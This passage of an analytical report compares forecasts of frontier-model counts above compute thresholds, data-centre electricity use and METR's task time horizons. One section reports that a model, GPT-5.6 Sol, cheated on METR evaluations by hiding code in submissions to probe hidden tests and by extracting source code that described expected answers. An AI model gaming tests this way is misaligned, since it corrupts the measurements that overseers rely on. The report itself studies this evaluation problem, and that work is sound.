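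The formula roughly reproduces the rise in older counts. Epoch AI found two models above 1e23 FLOP in 2020 and more than 40 released in 2023. The formula gives only a few for 2020, when the largest language model was barely above 1e23 FLOP, and 34 for 2023, with GPT-4 as the largest model. But a largest-model share that fits these two years may not fit 2028.

### Epoch AI's scenarios

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) instead treats the number of models released each year as an input and the total compute they need as a result. Epoch AI projects the size of the largest training run from spending on hardware, computing power per dollar and training duration. It then draws the sizes of the other models from the distribution observed between 2010 and 2024, adjusted for how many models it expects to be close to the largest in size.

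It includes only notable models, meaning those that are highly cited, state of the art or otherwise significant, and it counts each new training run once. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from V3, therefore count as one model.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive | High-to-low ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion | 33 |
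| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 | 4.6 |
| Models with over 10% of the largest run's compute in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 | 19 |
| Total above 1e26 FLOP by 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 | 8 |
| Total above 1e26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 | 8.7 |

In the conservative scenario, developers are disappointed by AI progress, so they finish the clusters already under construction and then stop expanding. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, and many developers can afford training runs nearly as large as the largest.

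Between scenarios, the three inputs together differ by more than the resulting counts do. By 2030 the threshold is so far below the largest run that additional spending moves few models across it. At these growth rates, developers release about 290 notable models from 2025 to 2029 in the conservative scenario and about 830 in the aggressive one. About a fifth of the models in the conservative scenario and nearly two thirds in the aggressive one exceed 1e26 FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, the number of models released and the fraction above the threshold each account for about half of the difference in counts.

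Epoch AI also varied its inputs one at a time. The number of models near the largest run strongly affects the count at first but has very little effect by 2030. The distribution of compute among models affects the count throughout, and using the 2010 pattern instead of the 2017 one can change it by up to a factor of two. Epoch AI nevertheless used the same distribution in all three scenarios because it found the distribution harder to interpret than spending. Uncertainty about the distribution appears only in the 80% interval around each scenario, so a reader who compares just the three central paths will miss it.

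The inputs to the median scenario imply slower growth in training compute than the 4.6x a year that Epoch AI gives for it. Spending rises from $3 billion at the start of 2025 to $200 billion in 2030, which is 2.3x a year. With computing power per dollar growing 1.3x a year and training duration 1.13x, training compute grows about 3.4x a year. For compute to grow 4.6x a year, spending would have to grow about 3.1x a year and reach about $900 billion in 2030.

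The aggressive scenario also needs an improbable amount of electricity. Epoch AI estimated that all the projected training runs in 2030 would together require about 50 GW in the median scenario and 700 GW in the aggressive one. It expected around 100 GW to be available worldwide for all AI uses by then. These totals already reflect cuts to the spending in both scenarios, which Epoch AI made because the first versions required too much power. It calls the aggressive case plausible but unlikely.

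### Why the two forecasts differ

Epoch AI's median forecast is 80 models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2028, while Kumar and Manning's is 81 by the end of that year. Interpolating between Epoch AI's figures for 2028 and 2030 gives about 140 by the end of 2028, close to the top of Kumar and Manning's interval. It is surprising that Epoch AI's count is higher, because it includes only notable models and so should be lower.

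The way compute is divided among the smaller models may explain the difference better than the largest model's share does. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest run uses about 20% of all training compute, close to the 16% in the rough calculation. With a largest run of 4.6e26 FLOP in 2025, the stated growth of 4.6x a year and a share of 20%, the formula gives 76 models above 1e26 by the end of 2028 if k is 1, and 142 if k is 0.6. Epoch AI doesn't use this formula, but its projection is similar to what the formula gives when k is 0.6. That exponent, which Kumar and Manning tried only as a test, may therefore be more realistic.

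Epoch AI also tested its method on past years. The method's estimate of new models in 2024 was off by an average of 5 across four high thresholds when it used data up to 2022, and by 8.5 when it used data up to 2019. For comparison, about 17 models above 1e25 FLOP came out in 2024. The test extrapolated training compute directly instead of deriving it from spending, so it provides little evidence about the inputs that distinguish the scenarios.

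### Models known to exceed the thresholds

Epoch AI's latest list has 33 publicly disclosed models above 1e25 FLOP. The newest date from May 2025, so today's number is certainly higher. About 21 of the 33 came out before 2025, close to the 23 or so that Kumar and Manning forecast. Another 12 came out in the first five months of 2025. The rough calculation gives about 23 for that whole year, so releases were keeping up with the forecast or slightly ahead of it.

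Epoch AI names 22 more models that are probably below the threshold but might be above it. When developers publish too little to calculate training compute, as they often do, Epoch AI estimates it from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. Of the 25 listed models with a numerical estimate, 12 are no more than 2.2 times above the threshold. Inflection-2.5 is on the list, although its developer's statement implies 8.4e24 FLOP, because it outperformed an earlier model trained with 1e25 FLOP.

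At the 1e26 FLOP threshold, a single estimate can change the count noticeably. Only two models on the list exceed it, Grok-3 at 4.6e26 and Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5e26. The list gives GPT-4.5 as 6.4e25, but EPRI's figure of 2e26 would put it above the threshold too. Grok 4 came out after the list ends, and Epoch AI still knew of no run larger than Grok 4 in September 2026. Epoch AI's median projection had 10 models above 1e26 by the start of 2026. Missing disclosures could easily explain a shortfall of this size.

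The count also depends on how a model is defined. Epoch AI doesn't count separate releases built on the same large model. It notes that EU guidelines treat a modified model as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If post-training used more compute, more variants would count as distinct models. Many models trained with far less compute than the largest run also fail the notability test. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 1e23 FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had a specific compute estimate.

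### Thresholds that move with the largest model

A regulator could avoid the rising count by setting the threshold relative to the largest training run. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers every model within one order of magnitude of the largest run to date. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend.

The formula shows why. If the threshold is always a tenth of the largest run, M / C is always 10, and for k = 1 the yearly number is

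models covered = (1/s) × ln(10)

The result does not depend on total compute. With a largest-model share of 16%, it is about 15 in every year. The count is stable because s and k are held constant, so it is not separate evidence that the number of leading models will stay the same.

The number could still be very different from 15. A share of 50% gives about 5 models a year, and a share of 5% gives 46. Epoch AI's scenarios have a similar range, from 3 to 56 models in 2030. Epoch AI also finds that the number of models near the largest run has grown 11% a year since 2010, but it calls that trend weak.

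A moving threshold can also jump when one developer trains a much larger model. At the end of 2024, the largest model on Epoch AI's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5e25 FLOP, so the rule would have covered models above 5e24 FLOP. A few months later, Grok-3 raised the cut-off to 4.6e25 FLOP. Only 6 of the 25 models with numerical estimates on the list are that large. A developer just below the new cut-off would have stopped being regulated because of a competitor's training run, and a regulator could apply the rule only if it knew how much compute that run used.

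Another option is to rank models, as Epoch AI does when it defines frontier models as those in the top 10 by training compute at release. One enormous run has little effect on such a rule, but the number of models covered each year still varies because more new models enter the top 10 when compute is growing quickly.

With a fixed threshold, the regulator's workload grows every year unless it raises the threshold. A threshold that moves with the largest training run keeps the workload manageable, but as that run grows, it exempts models that are no less capable than before. In the rough calculation, the moving threshold would be 2.4e27 FLOP in 2028, which would exempt a new model trained with as much compute as Grok 4. If algorithmic progress continued at 3x a year, that model would have about 27 times the effective compute of Grok 4.

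## Electricity forecasts for AI data centres

Electricity planners need forecasts well in advance because power plants and transmission lines take years to build, whereas a government can change a compute threshold fairly quickly. Their forecasts cover the electricity that all data centres use in a year, measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), which is a much broader quantity than the power drawn by the largest training run. A load of one gigawatt (GW) running all year uses about 8.8 TWh.

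### The IEA's four cases

The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) organises its forecast around four cases. According to the report, data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. In the Base Case, they use 945 TWh in 2030 and about 1,200 TWh in 2035. The report's chapter *Energy demand from AI* describes how the other three cases differ.

| Case | Change from Base | 2030, TWh | 2035, TWh | 2035 compared with Base |
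|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Stronger AI adoption, more resilient supply chains, faster construction | about 1,250 | over 1,700 | 45% higher |
| Base | None | 945 | about 1,200 | |
| High Efficiency | Faster efficiency gains in software, hardware and buildings | below Base | about 970 | 19% lower |
| Headwinds | Slower AI adoption, tight supply chains, local bottlenecks | about 700 | about 700 | 42% lower |

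Two of the 2030 figures are approximate. Consumption triples between 2024 and 2030 in Lift-Off and levels off at around 700 TWh after 2030 in Headwinds.

All four cases start from the same 415 TWh and use the same model, whose main input is the computer industry's projections of server shipments. High Efficiency also has the same demand for AI and other digital services as Base. The IEA's *Energy supply for AI* gives higher totals for 2035, such as 790 TWh in Headwinds, because it counts the electricity that power plants generate for data centres. The extra 13% or so is presumably lost before it reaches them, and mixing the two measures creates false differences between cases.

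### Demand accounts for most of the range

The cases for 2035 range from 700 TWh in Headwinds to 1,700 TWh in Lift-Off, a ratio of 2.4. Both of these cases vary adoption and construction. High Efficiency assumes the same demand for digital services as Base, so the gap between those two measures the effect of efficiency alone. Electricity use in Base is only 1.24 times that in High Efficiency, but 1.7 times that in Headwinds. Lift-Off is 1.45 times Base.

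The comparison slightly understates the effect of efficiency, because the IEA has no case in which efficiency improves more slowly than in Base. If such a case raised consumption by the same factor of 1.24, combining the efficiency cases with Lift-Off and Headwinds would widen the range to about 570–2,100 TWh. Efficiency would then account for a third of the log spread, and demand would still account for the other two thirds.

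"Demand" is an imprecise label here because Lift-Off and Headwinds change supply as well as demand. In Lift-Off, customers want more AI and suppliers build data centres faster. In Headwinds, AI adoption, chip deliveries and grid connections are all slower. A planner therefore can't use the four cases to estimate how much electricity consumption would fall if customers lost interest in AI but construction went smoothly.

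The High Efficiency Case probably overstates the energy saving, because cheaper AI attracts more use. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) describes this effect, known as the Jevons paradox, and reports that energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Yet consumption keeps rising, partly because video generation and AI agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer. A 24% increase in use would cancel the whole saving in the High Efficiency Case, and that increase is small compared with a tenfold fall in energy per task.

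### The slowdown after 2030

Data centre electricity consumption grows about 20% a year from 2024 to 2030 in the Lift-Off scenario, 15% in Base and 9% in Headwinds. After 2030, annual growth slows to 6–7% in Lift-Off, 5% in Base and zero in Headwinds. If growth in Base stayed at 15% after 2030, data centres would use about 1,900 TWh in 2035, more than in Lift-Off.

The slowdown therefore matters more than the choice between Base and Lift-Off, and every case that reaches 2035 includes a slowdown. Industry projections of server shipments cover only about five years, so the later part of each path depends much more on the agency's judgement. A planner who treats 1,700 TWh as the upper limit is assuming that growth will slow by about two thirds around 2030.

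### The 2026 update and the 2025 figures

In its 2026 update, the IEA kept all four cases and barely changed Base, its central projection, which now reaches 950 TWh in 2030. Lift-Off is now closer to Base for the next few years because shortages make very fast construction less likely. After 2030, the IEA says consumption could exceed even its highest case. Headwinds and High Efficiency are largely unchanged but diverge from Base somewhat later.

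The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts data centre electricity consumption in 2025 at 485 TWh, up 17% in a year and "in line with IEA projections". One year of growth at each case's average rate gives 453 TWh in Headwinds, 476 in Base and 498 in Lift-Off. The 2025 figure is within this range but almost midway between Base and Lift-Off, so it doesn't clearly favour either. It is an estimate, because the largest cloud companies had not yet reported their own consumption for the year.

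Electricity consumption by AI-focused data centres grew about 50% in 2025, while the world's total electricity demand grew 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. In the Base Case, their consumption triples to about 465 TWh by 2030, which requires growth of only 25% a year. If it kept growing 50% a year, it would exceed 1,100 TWh by 2030, more than the Base Case total for all data centres.

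The IEA expects physical shortages to prevent this. Buyers wait two to three years for transformers and about five for gas turbines, and a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. High-bandwidth memory is also scarce, and the IEA cites analysts who estimate that current memory production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027.

These shortages are a good reason to doubt growth of 50% a year, but they don't justify the Base Case all the way to 2030. In the Base Case, manufacturers ship around 20 GW of AI servers in 2030, less than memory makers can already support. The financial figures also look low. The IEA estimates that its forecast needs $3.9 trillion of investment from 2026 to 2030, or $780 billion a year on average. Leading cloud companies have announced $715 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it for data centres. Unless construction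 becomes much more expensive, the Base Case requires that spending to almost stop growing.

The AI compute forecasts are far higher than the IEA's. The AI Futures Project's unpublished update put AI data centres at 300 GW in 2030. If they drew half of that on average, they would use about 1,300 TWh, nearly three times the Base Case figure for AI-focused data centres and slightly more than the Lift-Off total for all data centres worldwide. The starting points are compatible, since the IEA's figures imply an average load of about 18 GW in 2025 and Europe 2031 puts AI capacity at 30 GW at the start of 2026. The forecasts differ almost entirely in growth, which is threefold in the Base Case and tenfold in the AI compute forecasts. Of the growth rates in the Base Case, the 25% a year for AI looks most likely to be too low.

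### Additions and efficiency in the same scenario

Unlike the IEA's High Efficiency Case, which changes one assumption, many other forecasts change several at once. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and Apple. It uses a language model to read company reports, policy documents and news, and to predict where each company will build. Together, the companies' data centres used about 118 TWh in 2024. By 2030 they use 239 TWh in the conservative scenario and 295 TWh in the optimistic one, where "optimistic" means faster construction.

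Chen and colleagues write that each scenario sets both the rate of new data-centre additions and the efficiency gains at all sites. Together, the two settings change consumption by a factor of 1.23, but it isn't clear how much each contributes or in which direction the efficiency setting moves the total. If the optimistic scenario combines faster construction with faster efficiency gains, the two effects partly cancel, and construction alone would produce a wider range. If it combines faster construction with slower efficiency gains, both effects increase consumption.

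The paper's equations do not fully explain the difference between its scenarios. Electricity use at new AI sites grows 15%, 25% or 35% a year depending on the scenario, while use at existing sites grows 10% a year in all three. No efficiency term differs between scenarios. At 10% a year, the original 118 TWh grows to 209 TWh by 2030, which leaves 30 TWh for new sites in the conservative scenario and 86 TWh in the optimistic one, a ratio of 2.9. Growth of 35% rather than 15% would produce a ratio of 2.2 after five years or 2.6 after six. Efficiency might explain the remaining difference, but so might the averaging over possible siting patterns or some other detail of the simulation.

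Chen and colleagues told the language model to use efficiency gains of 1% to 3% a year. Over six years, the difference between those rates changes consumption by more than a tenth, which is roughly half the gap between the scenarios.

The forecast depends more on the fixed 10% annual growth of existing sites than on anything the scenarios vary. At 15% a year, consumption in the conservative scenario would be about 303 TWh, higher than the published optimistic figure. At 5%, consumption in the optimistic scenario would fall to 244 TWh. The published range of 239 to 295 TWh is narrow mostly because all the scenarios use the same growth rate for existing sites.

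Another fixed input, AI's share of each company's computing, oddly lowers the forecast. Chen and colleagues divide AI consumption at new sites by this share to get total consumption there. Amazon's share doubles from 30% in 2025 to 60% in 2030, which halves the total for a given amount of AI consumption. In the conservative scenario, AI consumption grows 15% a year and so roughly doubles over the same five years, leaving Amazon's new sites using about as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025.

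As a check, the paper starts from the IEA's figure of 945 TWh for 2030. It assumes that hyperscale (very large) data centres use 70% of this and that the six companies use 40% of the hyperscale share, which gives 265 TWh. This is near the middle of the paper's range, which gives some support to the overall level but none to any particular split between additions and efficiency.

Bundled scenarios are still useful to a grid operator who wants to test a plan, because construction and efficiency may well change together, and the operator needs a few consistent futures more than a list of separate effects. But the operator can't tell from the scenarios whether to watch construction or efficiency.

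### One technology path for AI video

In *Measured from the feed*, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) chose the opposite design for services that generate video from a written prompt. They recorded 3.3 million videos from the public feed of OpenAI's Sora over 54 days, tracked a counter on the website of another service, HeyGen, for 90 days, and added figures disclosed by six other providers. For 2026, they estimate about 7.2 billion videos and 724 gigawatt-hours (0.7 TWh) of electricity. More than half of the videos in the disclosed total come from xAI's Grok Imagine, so the estimate depends heavily on one company's claim.

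Three scenarios run from 2026 to 2030 and share their assumptions about technology. In each, software improvements cut the energy needed for a given video by about 10% a year, providers keep their chips busier, and Nvidia's newer B200 chips replace nearly all of the H100s.

- In Usage stagnation, the number of videos, their resolution and their length stay at 2026 levels, and so does the energy used for each training run.
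- In the Reference scenario, the number of videos grows 12.8-fold, resolution and length increase, and training runs use 15% more energy each year.
- In Mass adoption, the number of videos grows 60-fold, and everything else matches the Reference scenario.

Electricity use in 2030 is 0.4 TWh under Usage stagnation, 54 TWh in the Reference scenario and 250 TWh under Mass adoption. Different pairs of these figures support different conclusions about the effect of each driver.

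| Comparison | What differs | Ratio of electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| Usage stagnation, 2030 to 2026 | Technology | 0.61 |
| Reference to Usage stagnation, 2030 | Number of videos, resolution, length, training energy | 122 |
| Mass adoption to Reference, 2030 | Number of videos | 4.7 |

The first row shows the effect of efficiency alone, because only the technology changes under Usage stagnation. Better technology cuts the energy per video by 58% but total electricity by only 39%. The difference comes from training, which uses about a third of the electricity in 2026 and doesn't become more efficient in the model. Applying the 58% cut to the other two thirds gives almost exactly the published total.

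The last row isolates the number of videos. The middle row is the most striking but the least informative, because it combines four changes. Coignion and colleagues report enough detail to separate most of them. Higher resolution and longer clips alone would raise the energy per video 20.9-fold, while the number of videos grows 12.8-fold. On a log scale, quality (resolution and clip length) accounts for about 54% of the combined effect and the number of videos for 46%. Quality therefore contributes slightly more in the paper's Reference scenario, although the paper calls demand the driver and quality the mechanism.

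All three scenarios assume the same path of technological improvement, so they don't show what would happen if technology improved faster or slower. The paper calls its rate of software improvement arbitrary and tests it separately. Varying it from zero to 30% a year changes the Reference scenario's emissions in 2030 by a factor of 4.1, nearly as much as the factor of 4.7 between the Reference and Mass adoption scenarios. The conclusion that demand outweighs efficiency therefore depends on the range chosen for each. The argument that efficiency can't offset growth of this size is stronger, since keeping emissions at the 2026 level would take software improvements of about 75% a year.

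Coignion and colleagues describe the "Reference scenario" as a lower bound on demand and a conservative baseline, although its name suggests a best guess. They point out that the number of tokens Google's AI products process each month rose about 330-fold between May 2024 and May 2026, far faster than the growth they assume for video.

The estimate for AI video can't be a strict lower bound, because the paper's Usage stagnation scenario has less demand. The paper also cites OpenAI's closure of Sora in 2026 as evidence that use can shrink quickly. "Conservative" describes only the number of videos, and a ninefold rise in the energy per video after four years of better technology is not obviously cautious. Mass adoption would take more than half of the electricity that AI-focused data centres use in the IEA's Base Case, and the paper treats it as an illustration, not a forecast.

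### A range that comes from two multipliers

Chen, Gao and Zou (2026), in *Green AI Carbon Optimizer*, estimate the world's total AI energy use from the energy needed to train large models. They fitted a curve to 26 models that relates training energy to the number of parameters, projected it to 2030 and then multiplied the result three times:

AI energy = training energy × (1 + inference ratio) × PUE × ecosystem multiplier

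The inference ratio, 50 by default, is the energy used to run models divided by the energy used to train them. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), 1.3 by default, is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment, so it includes cooling and other overhead. The ecosystem multiplier, 10 by default, accounts for energy used outside the data centre, before and after the work done there.

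In the Moderate scenario, these settings give 134 TWh in 2030. The multipliers produce this estimate by increasing a training energy of only about 0.2 TWh 663-fold. When Chen, Gao and Zou vary the inference ratio from 20 to 100 and the ecosystem multiplier from 5 to 20, the estimate ranges from 27.6 to 530.4 TWh.

| Input | Low | High | Effect on the estimate | Share of log spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
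| Inference ratio | 20 | 100 | 4.8x | 47% |
| Ecosystem multiplier | 5 | 20 | 4x | 42% |
| PUE | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5x | 11% |

The published range has a high-to-low ratio of 19, the product of the first two effects. The inputs vary by factors of 5 and 4, which would give a ratio of 20, but the formula adds 1 to the inference ratio, so the estimate rises from 21 to 101 times the training energy instead of from 20 to 100. Varying PUE as well would raise the ratio to 28.

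This ratio does not depend on the 26 models, the fitted curve or the projection to 2030, which all cancel out. The range reflects the authors' uncertainty about two inputs that they did not measure. In the estimates for AI video, running models takes about twice as much energy as training them, rather than 50 times as much. Video is only one use of AI, and the energy used to train video models is also uncertain, but a ratio of 2 would cut the Moderate estimate from 134 to about 8 TWh.

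The ecosystem multiplier also makes the result hard to compare with other forecasts. At its default value of 10, only a tenth of the 134 TWh is electricity used in data centres. The IEA's figures imply that AI-focused data centres used about 150 TWh in 2025, more than ten times the Moderate scenario's 13 TWh for 2030. Slow growth in training energy explains part of this gap. Even in the highest scenario, the energy per training run grows about 1.65x a year, whereas EPRI expects the power drawn by the largest run to grow 2.6x.

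The four main scenarios have a much wider range, from 7 TWh in Green AI to 1,436 TWh in Baseline, the highest despite its name. They vary the growth of model size, the rate of hardware improvement and the number of large training runs each year together. Chen, Gao and Zou publish every setting, so a reader can calculate how much each factor contributes. Over five years, model size accounts for about 43% of the log spread between the highest and lowest scenarios, hardware for 31% and the number of training runs for 26%.

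## METR's extrapolation of how long a task AI can complete

METR extrapolates the time horizon of AI models by date, rather than forecasting compute or electricity. It doesn't break the growth rate down into spending, chip efficiency and other drivers, so a forecaster chooses only the doubling time. Extending the trend also assumes that whatever lengthened time horizons in the past, including growth in compute, will continue to do so.

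### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, and the longest take about 30 hours. Skilled people were timed on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts, or an estimate if nobody succeeded.

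An AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and β determines how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours. The 80% time horizon implied by its figures is about 70 minutes, so β is about 0.6.

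A 12-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, not to how long a model can work unattended. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, work that many people could do in parallel doesn't count as long, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks.

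The result also depends on which people METR times. In a small test on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the staff who maintained the code. If that ratio held for longer work, a task that takes a contractor a working month would take an experienced insider one to four days.

### Extrapolating to one working month

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every 207 days, or seven months, since 2019. They extrapolated this trend to a time horizon of 167 hours, the working time in a month. A new employee becomes useful after about a month, so they thought a model with this time horizon might be able to pick up the background knowledge a job requires.

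Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of around 50 minutes. At one doubling every 207 days, reaching 167 hours would take about 7.6 doublings, or 4.3 years, which gives mid-2029. Kwa and colleagues have published two ranges for this date, one from late 2028 to early 2031 and the other an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Kwa and colleagues tested the forecast date by randomly altering their data 10,000 times for each source of error. They resampled the tasks, attempts and models, changed the settings of the curve fit, and multiplied every task length by a random factor. The interval stayed about two years wide because these changes rarely slowed growth much below one doubling every eight months. Using only models from 2024 and 2025 moved the date much further and put half the probability in late 2026 and 2027. They had little confidence in that version because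 it relied on only seven models.

The 80% interval leaves out future changes in the trend and any difference between the test tasks and real work. Kwa and colleagues say these account for most of their uncertainty, so the interval is much too narrow to use as a forecast of when such a model will arrive.

The growth rate strongly affects METR's forecast over long periods, as another of its calculations shows. Starting from OpenAI's o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes, and assuming a doubling time of 218 days, METR projected that AI would reach a time horizon of one month 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving o1's measured time horizon delays that date by 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long delays it by 4.8 years.

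METR also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, but both fitted the data poorly. It rejected more flexible curves, including some in which each doubling comes faster than the last, because extra parameters fitted to about a dozen AI models would probably capture noise.

### The fitting period as the scenario

The choice of which years to include in METR's extrapolation has the same effect as low and high scenarios, which METR doesn't publish. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of tasks, along with doubling times for three periods. The last column of the table starts from 12 hours in February 2026 and applies each rate to the 3.8 doublings needed to reach 167 hours.

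| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | 167 hours reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6x | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9x | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17x | January 2027 |

The dates are only 13 months apart because the target is close, but after two years the fastest rate gives a time horizon 23 times as long as the slowest.

All three periods include the newest models, so even the slowest rate reflects some of the recent acceleration. None of the three rates represents a slowdown. A forecaster who uses 196.5 days as the low scenario assumes that growth will be at least as fast as its long-run average, although Kwa and colleagues expected compute limits to slow it somewhat.

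The projected date also depends on the starting model. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 320 minutes in METR's January table. Starting from it gives February 2027 at the fastest rate and July 2028 at the slowest. The date at the slowest rate moves by five months because Opus 4.6 more than doubled the record in about ten weeks.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, did not anticipate that jump. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January she forecast 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours.

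### Too few long tasks

Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original set. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated how long the other 26 take. No task takes more than 30 hours, which is less than a fifth of a working month.

METR's progress report for February 2026 describes the enlarged set as nearly saturated. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Going from 12 to 16 hours takes 0.4 doublings, so METR cannot currently measure the other 3.4 doublings to a working month reliably.

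Longer tasks are expensive to add. One human attempt at a one-month task would cost about $24,000 at the $144 an hour that Kwa and colleagues use for a Google engineer. The original study used 2,529 hours of human attempts, which would cover only 15 attempts at a task that long. Realistic long tasks also often need human graders.

When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the shape of the fitted curve largely determines where it crosses 50%. METR showed this by recalculating Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve the model's results. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the original curve too shallow, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length.

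METR's March 2026 correction concerned the same weakness. Its software had penalized steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty reduced the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The mistake had raised the results of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones, which made growth look faster and the January doubling times a little too short. If the time horizons of only the newest models fell by 20%, the fastest doubling time would lengthen from 88.6 days to about 93.

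Other choices have larger effects. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over 7. Most of that drop comes from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop reflects how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

Errors in the task lengths also tend to inflate the newest results, because the tasks with the longest estimated lengths are more likely to be overestimated than underestimated. METR found that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Its rough adjustment for this bias lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 to between 7 and 8 hours, although METR cannot rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

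METR's interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon, from 5.3 to 66 hours, affects the forecast date more than the choice of fitting period does. At the slowest growth rate, starting from 66 hours gives a one-month time horizon in October 2026, while starting from 5.3 hours gives it two years later, in October 2028. The fastest and slowest growth rates give dates 13 months apart.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

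In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

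METR normally counts attempts in which a model cheats as failures, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This gives GPT-5.6 a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, slightly less than Opus 4.6 achieved in February. Counting those attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR also tried discarding them, but this removed the data for several long tasks. The result was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

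The lowest and highest figures are more than 4.5 doublings apart, a larger gap than the 3.8 doublings in the whole extrapolation from Opus 4.6 to a working month. Depending on the scoring rule, GPT-5.6 Sol either did not improve on the February record or had already passed one month. The table shows how long the trend would take to cover this gap and the smaller ones.

| Difference in measurement | Doublings | Time at 88.6 days per doubling | Time at 196.5 days per doubling |
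|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating as failure or success | over 4.5 | over 13 months | over 29 months |
| Opus 4.6, ends of the interval | 3.6 | 11 months | 23 months |
| Opus 4.6, all tasks or private tasks only | 0.7 | 2 months | 5 months |
| Opus 4.6, with or without adjustment for errors in task length | 0.7 | 2 months | 4 months |
| March correction, at most | 0.3 | 1 month | 2 months |

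Counting every cheating attempt as a success is clearly too generous, because the model did not do the task as intended, but counting them all as failures may be too strict, because the model might have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating. The true value may well lie between the two results, but the test can't show where. METR adds that the wording of its prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

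METR has since used other kinds of evidence. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Its November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes diagnostics for time horizons. The title also includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

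### Is the faster rate real, and will it last?

The best evidence for a real acceleration comes from models released after the original study. On the old set of tasks, METR measured time horizons of 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, released nine months later. That is a doubling about every 115 days, close to the 109 days METR found for all models since 2024 on those tasks. With a seven-month doubling time, the horizon would have reached only about 140 minutes. The change of tasks in January 2026 can't explain this difference because both measurements came before it. But METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this result doesn't rule out the slower trend.

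The new tasks made growth look faster. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, and its estimate since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. Older models did worse on the new tasks. The time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. In the extrapolation from 12 hours, shortening the doubling time from 109 to 89 days brings the date for month-long tasks forward by 11 weeks.

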